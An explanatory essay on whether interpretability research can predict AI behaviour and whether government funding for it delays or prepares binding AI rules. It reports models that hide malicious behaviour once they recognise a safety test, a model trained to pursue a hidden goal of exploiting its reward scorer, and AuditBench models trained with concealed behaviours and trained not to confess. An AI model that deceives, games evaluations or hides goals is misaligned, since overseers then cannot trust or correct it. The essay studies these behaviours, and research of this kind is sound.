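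The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The problem arose partly because the autoencoder discarded information. When they trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new prompts, but by less than 0.003 on familiar ones. An agency that tested the system only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

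The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have scored well just by checking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

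In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at this kind of data checking. They recall in a post on the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a stronger method to compare against. The study was peer-reviewed, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects.

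The linear probe is good news for officials who want methods that keep working in unfamiliar conditions, but it identified a property of the user's request and did not predict what the model would do. Even a near-perfect ranking can produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose an agency's system receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, and the agency sets a threshold that flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Its staff would have to check about 5,000 false alarms a day to find at most 100 real cases.

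### When a correct reading misleads

Predicting the model's behaviour is harder, because a researcher can read an activation correctly and still be wrong about what it does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish". When they swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

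The lens can also miss information the model uses. Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking their length. Number words appeared in the lens when the researchers asked for the length, but not when Claude was just continuing the text with correct line breaks. Anthropic says most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the activity the lens detects. If a harmful habit became as automatic as line-breaking, the lens might show no sign of it.

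Gurnee and colleagues also studied how models behave when they don't recognise a test. During some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these words from the activations, some models showed previously hidden malicious behaviour. This result is the most relevant to Ball's worry about o3 and to DARPA's warning that capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn they are in one.

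Nanda considers this evidence less reliable than the spider experiment. Removing a word from the activations may simply make the model less likely to write it, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may act differently for that reason alone. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

Interpretability research can therefore help predict a system's behavior when someone can say in advance what to look for and supply labelled examples. The White House and DARPA want more. To meet that goal, a researcher would have to study an agent's internals and correctly predict what it will do on an unfamiliar mission more often than a colleague who had only watched it work.

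### Fifty-six models with something to hide

An audit tests whether researchers can find a problem that nobody has described to them. Lindsey and colleagues studied the internals of a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal: getting high scores from the flawed scoring system used in its training. One of the flaws was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the flaws were active in every conversation, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model answered "vegetables" instead. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew which flaws the model had learned, and a real auditor would not.

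*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a tougher and much larger test. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation, or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool, and compared the results with those of an agent that could only chat with the model.

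| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
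| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the models' internals. Tools that did use them helped on the models easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any kind of model. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability, so they had no obvious motive to produce this result.

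Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could fail even when a tool produced the right clue, because the agent didn't use the tool enough, couldn't tell the clue from noise, or didn't turn it into a correct guess. These failures don't prove that the internal tools are useless, since a skilled person or a stronger AI model might do better with the same clues. But the test was also lenient in one respect. Every model contained something hidden, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that didn't.

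Auditing models is getting harder as they improve. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that it was "starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up. VandeHei and Allen quote him as a reason to expect more of this research, but he was also admitting that existing techniques are falling behind.

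### Correlation and scale

DARPA concedes in its June report that many current methods offer "only correlational insight" and that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". The first criticism applies to probes, which don't show what information the model uses, and to the Jacobian lens when researchers only read from it. It applies less to the Dallas and spider experiments, in which researchers changed an internal step and got the answer they predicted. DARPA acknowledges this progress but calls it academic proof of concept.

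The complaint about scale applies more to people's time than to computing. Nanda reports that the lens seems to work well when researchers build it from only ten short prompts, which he thinks is feasible even for the most advanced models. Probes need even less computing. But experts have to interpret the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Most of that material was logs and written reasoning, which are far easier to read than activations.

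DARPA proposes automated explanation as a remedy. AuditBench is an early trial of something similar, and its results aren't encouraging, because the agent often failed to use good clues. Automation may well improve as AI models do, but an agency would then rely on one model it doesn't understand to explain another.

### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists can point to the pace of the work. In 2025 researchers traced single prompts through one small model. Sixteen months later they had tested a less resource-intensive method on several models, and a competitor had reproduced the main results. Lindsey and colleagues argue that their results set a lower bound on how useful such tools can become. They also argue that the hardest part of understanding a model is often coming up with the right hypothesis. For example, someone has to suspect that a model favours chocolate before they can test for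 it with a probe or a few questions.

Sceptics such as Smith and colleagues reasonably reply that if autoencoders were a big advance, it "should not be so hard" to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They also doubt related techniques, including the kind behind the Dallas graph, and suspect that the field has invested too much in them. After the experiment they made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but didn't abandon the tools, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind released what VandeHei and Allen describe as the largest open set of interpretability tools so far.

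The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they are judging autoencoders on different tasks. Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could detect something the researchers had already defined, and a probe did better. The optimists care most about discovering things nobody has defined, and Smith and colleagues also see some promise in using autoencoders for that.

Nanda worked on both of the sceptical autoencoder studies, yet he calls the July 2026 paper "fantastic". He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations but less good at confirming them, and he predicts that it will miss important things and raise many false alarms. His view seems the most accurate one of the field so far. It fits the question-mark feature, which the DeepMind team found with an autoencoder and confirmed by looking at the data. It also fits AuditBench, where clues from the model's internals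 were sometimes right but the agent couldn't rely on them.

### The decision to deploy

An audit that finds warning signs could be very useful to an official deciding whether to deploy a model. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to write malicious code, they saw the words "secretly" and "trick" in the lens. An agency that saw the same words when examining a system it was about to buy would have good reason to wait and investigate, even though they might be a false alarm.

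An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. She orders an audit that never raises a false alarm and would catch such a behaviour 47% of the time, about the success rate of the internal tools on AuditBench's easiest models. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has the behaviour falls only to about 5.6%. To bring it below 1%, the audit would have to catch about 91% of dangerous behaviours.

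Lindsey and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own method in 2025. They wrote that finding no problem would provide only a "very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance they had missed something. They called the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for anyone who wants to guarantee that powerful AI is under control.

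DARPA is more realistic about what interpretability can deliver than the White House was in the Action Plan. It treats interpretability as one part of an assurance case (much the same as a safety case), alongside predictive tests, monitoring and containment. Weak evidence from a model's internals can still contribute to such a case if the other parts are strong. But DARPA's report doesn't name any system that an agency has accepted or rejected based on evidence from the system's internals.

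Interpretability research therefore does worst at meeting the White House's main demand, which is to give officials the confidence to use AI in high-stakes work. Researchers are currently better at finding reasons to hold a system back than at showing that it is safe to use.

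## Does public backing for interpretability delay binding rules or prepare for them?

If researchers cannot yet show that a model is safe, a government that funds them must still decide what to require of AI companies. It can wait for better science before writing binding rules, or regulate with current methods and improve the rules later. Critics fear that supporting research makes waiting easier. Many supporters of interpretability reply that regulators cannot enforce a rule about something they can't measure.

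### The delay argument

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. Governments have limited time and political capital to spend on AI.
2. Funding research lets them show that they are acting, at little cost.
3. They then put off binding rules until the science matures.

Several critics make parts of this argument, though mostly about companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that AI laboratories will use alignment work to look responsible and "avoid harder safety mandates". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) comes closer to criticizing governments. It compares recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' habit of asking for more research whenever regulation threatened. It quotes S. J. Green, a head of research at British American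 Tobacco who helped the company delay action on smoking and later broke with it. Green called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco only partly fits interpretability. Tobacco companies used research to cast doubt on a danger, while the White House publicly admits that experts don't understand advanced AI. That admission makes the problem harder to deny later.

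The premise about limited attention is also weak here. The White House's passage on interpretability is very short, and the DARPA and NSF staff who run AI Forge would not be drafting licensing laws if the programme didn't exist. The less attention the research takes from policymakers, the less it can crowd out. If the research delays rules, it probably does so by reassuring people.

### A speech in London and a veto in Sacramento

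The best evidence that such backing serves as reassurance comes from Britain. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given in October, Sunak (2023) said his government would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he said, Britain was learning to evaluate AI models itself. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and in the speech he announced the AI Safety Institute and told the public they should have "peace of mind".

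This is almost exactly what the delay argument predicts, and three years later Britain still has no general AI law. But Sunak's first reason for not rushing was the principle that government should encourage innovation, so he might have held back even if the science had been mature. He was also talking about safety testing and did not mention interpretability. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the premise that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and what it does.

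In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most advanced models. Casper and colleagues quote his veto message, which called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". They also quote a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harms from advanced models. In those passages Newsom and Lofgren were asking for proof of danger, and neither mentioned interpretability. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the state's disclosure law. The demand for better evidence may have delayed a binding law by a year and made it less strict, but it did not prevent one.

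Casper and colleagues offer a way to tell when poor understanding of AI is a good reason to delay regulation and when it is an excuse. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but it strengthens the case for process rules, because incident reports and risk assessments produce the missing information. By this test, Sunak had an argument against licensing models but not against making companies report accidents. The White House has a weaker case because it opposed Utah's bill on safety plans and incident reports while complaining that AI is poorly understood.

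Opponents of process rules worry that these rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information the rules produced persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

They also checked which of fifteen such evidence-gathering measures each government had adopted by February 2025. The EU had a government AI institute and eight of the other measures, and South Korea combined an institute with model registration and compulsory risk assessments, so government research can coexist with rules. The United States, Britain and Canada had fully adopted only one measure each, an AI institute, which is consistent with the delay argument.

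Companies might also cause delay by swamping officials with technical material that only the companies can judge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy, found no sign of this. Businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters or cite research more often. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations. The study covers only formal comments, so companies may still have more influence in private meetings.

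### A developer that looks safer than it is

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, raised a related worry in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (Segerie, 2023). He was criticising how safety researchers spend their time, not what governments fund. He argued that other methods would usually serve the goals of interpretability better. He also thought the research could do harm by creating a false sense of control. He had once spent five hours on the mechanisms of small language models and come away thinking he understood much more than he did.

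A company can create the same impression in other people. Segerie suspected that the big laboratories did some safety research to make their work on more capable models look legitimate, though he said this wasn't unique to interpretability. *Beware safety-washing* lists ways a company can do this, such as choosing whichever approach to safety suits it or publicising a safety team that has little power.

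Some experimental evidence suggests that interpretability tools can create false confidence. MIT Technology Review describes a small study of data scientists who used these tools on realistic tasks. The tools helped some of them find missing data, but many trusted the charts too much or misread them. Participants became more willing to deploy a model even when they felt something was wrong, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations so that they made no sense. Huang and Hooker, in *When AI Transparency Backfires*, add that many organisations have adopted such tools under pressure from regulators, boards and customers. If trained data scientists can trust these tools too much, a legislator looking at a diagram of a chatbot's "thoughts" could too. But this is a guess, since the study involved data scientists, simpler tools and no decisions about legislation.

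Segerie's critics thought he was asking for too much too early. Richard Ngo, replying to *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, compared him to someone demanding the practical uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would excuse any line of research, and that people still had to weigh its benefits against its harms. He later conceded that some of his claims were wrong and that the field had more promise than he had thought, partly because of sparse autoencoders. That concession may have been too generous, since sparse autoencoders did badly against simple probes in Google DeepMind's test. He still thought that coordination, including regulation, mattered more than interpretability.

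His critique is therefore a better argument for funding other work alongside interpretability research than for stopping it. He wanted more technical work on audits, licensing and monitoring, all of which a regulator would need.

### Something an inspector can measure

The argument that public backing prepares for binding rules is that interpretability research could help regulators enforce them. Suppose a law banned the release of any model that deliberately hides its abilities during safety tests. A company could dispute a finding based only on a low score, but a reliable test of the model's internals would give an inspector evidence beyond the score.

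*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that evaluations of this kind are probably feasible already, because evaluators can use even a correlation to decide where to look. It also describes a more ambitious goal. If researchers could list every component of a network and found none related to biological weapons, they could predict that the model probably couldn't help anyone make them.

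Segerie doubted that such a list would help regulators, though they would want one. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun, and the danger usually lies in broader abilities, such as hacking. Researchers are also far from a complete list. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models by April 2025, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts, too few for an inspector to certify that it contains no dangerous ones.

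A test used in law also has to remain reliable when companies try to pass it. Amodei compares interpretability to an exam that is useful only as long as nobody trains the model on the answers. If a law allowed developers to release a model only after it passed a published test of its internals, every developer would have a reason to train the model on that test. Inspectors would have to keep some of their tests secret and replace them regularly.

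Legislators can sometimes write binding rules before anyone has a way to measure interpretability. The United States required lenders to explain credit refusals before large neural networks existed, and Amodei points out that such rules now keep opaque models out of mortgage assessments. Congress could take the same approach to advanced AI if it were willing to keep some systems off the market until their developers could explain them.

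### Amodei's three proposals

Amodei's essay is the best-known attempt to combine the research with rules. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025), he argued that many of the risks of AI come from not being able to see how it works. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, which would reveal deception, power-seeking and other faults before release. He made three proposals:

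- Companies, universities and independent researchers should do more of the research.
- Governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.
- Democracies should use export controls on chips to stay ahead of China, which would give the research time to mature.

Amodei opposed making the scans compulsory "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. The immaturity of interpretability is a reasonable ground for postponing such a rule, since the best audits still miss many hidden behaviours. He still supported rules requiring disclosure, which he expected to let companies learn from one another and to show the public which companies were behaving more responsibly.

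His case for export controls depends on timing. He argued that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use some of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If China drew level, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. But by his own estimates, the lead would probably be too short. He thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he expected a reliable MRI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035, which leaves a gap of at least three years. Anthropic's nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 would fit the timetable better, but Hubinger's warning in September 2026 that auditing was getting harder is discouraging for that goal.

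In a footnote, Amodei gave another reason for the research. He doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down without truly compelling evidence of danger, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". If he is right, the research could prepare for limits by persuading people that they are necessary. But it could also delay them, because legislators who expect such evidence may treat its absence as a reason to wait, even though an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

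Anthropic would benefit from many of these proposals. A disclosure law would make its rivals publish the kind of safety policy that Anthropic already had, and chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Independent support for the proposals is therefore more valuable, though Anthropic's interest in them doesn't make them wrong.

The White House backed the research in the package but opposed disclosure rules in Utah and loosened the chip controls.

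### Who relies on the evidence, and who wants rules as well

If interpretability were already preparing the way for regulation, at least one law or safety review should depend on it. The laws on explaining credit decisions already depend on interpretability in the broad sense of the word. But neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California, New York and Illinois make a model's release depend on evidence from its internals.

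Safety cases are a little further along. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a proposal to include sparse autoencoders in the safety cases for advanced systems, where they could help reveal sabotage or deception before deployment. It also notes the main difficulty, which is that researchers struggle to show that the features capture every worrying pattern of reasoning. The proposal is still far from a system in which officials refuse to approve a model because of what an autoencoder found.

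Supporters of interpretability research outside government, including ARI and the Federation of American Scientists, have mostly wanted rules too, or at least for states to stay free to make them. The trade groups that praised the Action Plan for cutting red tape did not mention interpretability. If the research were useful for holding off regulation, the groups most opposed to regulation would have had good reason to promote it.

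### Does military money steer the research?

A separate objection is that a programme led by DARPA will study the military's problems and neglect the ones a civilian regulator would face. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined 7,187 documents from US defence grant calls issued between 2007 and 2023, and found that even calls for "basic research" pushed applicants towards military uses. One fellowship advertised "blue sky" research with no particular application in mind, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. The fellowship also aimed to train students for the defence workforce.

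Widder and colleagues identify a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a technology, admit that it has a flaw, and use the flaw to justify more research money. The White House's argument for interpretability research fits this pattern well. A regulator might have treated the same flaw as a reason to delay some uses of the technology.

There are good replies to this argument. Widder and colleagues found influence in both directions, with new techniques appearing in defence calls soon after academics took them up. The military also doesn't always want more of a technology. In some earlier calls, officials barred applicants from using deep learning because they thought it too fragile for military systems. A method for finding deception in a military planning system would probably work on a public chatbot, and AI Forge's preference for open-source licences would let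 a civilian agency use it. Widder and colleagues also chose which calls to read closely and did not study the resulting research, so they can't say how much the money changed it.

The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of research problems. A consumer agency might want to know whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users, but DARPA's first fifteen challenges give universities little reason to study that. A civilian programme alongside AI Forge would be a better remedy than asking DARPA to stop.

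### Does understanding models make them more powerful?

Segerie also warned that interpretability could speed up AI development. Researchers can read the answer a language model would give if it stopped halfway through its layers. If the remaining layers wouldn't change that answer, a company can skip them and save money. For example, if half of a model's tokens needed only half the layers, the company would save about a quarter of the computing used to run the model. It could use the savings to serve more customers or train a bigger model.

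*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats such gains as a benefit, and suggests that knowing where a model stores its knowledge could also make further training more efficient. Segerie thought developers would find these uses more easily than safety uses because speed, unlike safety, is easy to measure. Research on "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, gives him some support, since *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that interpretability methods which alter a model's activity have not yet produced competitive results there. A textbook from CeSIA, Segerie's organisation, still lists unintended gains in capability among the drawbacks of interpretability.

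One reply is that regulators need to know what models can do, and interpretability can show that a model is more capable than it looks. A commenter on Segerie's post cited a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. Another reply is that AI companies already spend so much on making models faster and more capable that a few university grants would add little. This second reply is convincing at AI Forge's present size, but less so for a large national effort. The White House is unlikely to see capability gains as a drawback, since it wants American AI to become more capable.

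### What would tell delay from preparation

A government preparing for rules could say in advance what would trigger them. It could announce, for example, that developers must test for sandbagging once outside researchers can catch 90% of planted cases with a false alarm rate below 1%. If researchers met that standard and the government then raised it to 95%, delay would be the better explanation for its support of the research. Neither the Action Plan nor AI Forge's challenges include such a commitment.

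The EU's support for interpretability comes closest to preparing for binding rules, because its Code of Practice ties companies' obligations to the state of the art, though interpretability methods are not yet reliable enough to raise that standard. Britain under Sunak is the clearest case of delay, since he offered research instead of legislation and set no condition for when legislation would follow.

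The United States is not a good example of public backing for interpretability either delaying binding rules or preparing for them. The most useful evidence of delay would be a record of officials dropping a draft rule because research was under way, but the reported reasons for weakening the draft order on testing were industry resistance and competition with China. Officials who object to rules for those reasons would probably do so even without an interpretability programme, and they might object just as much if the research succeeded.
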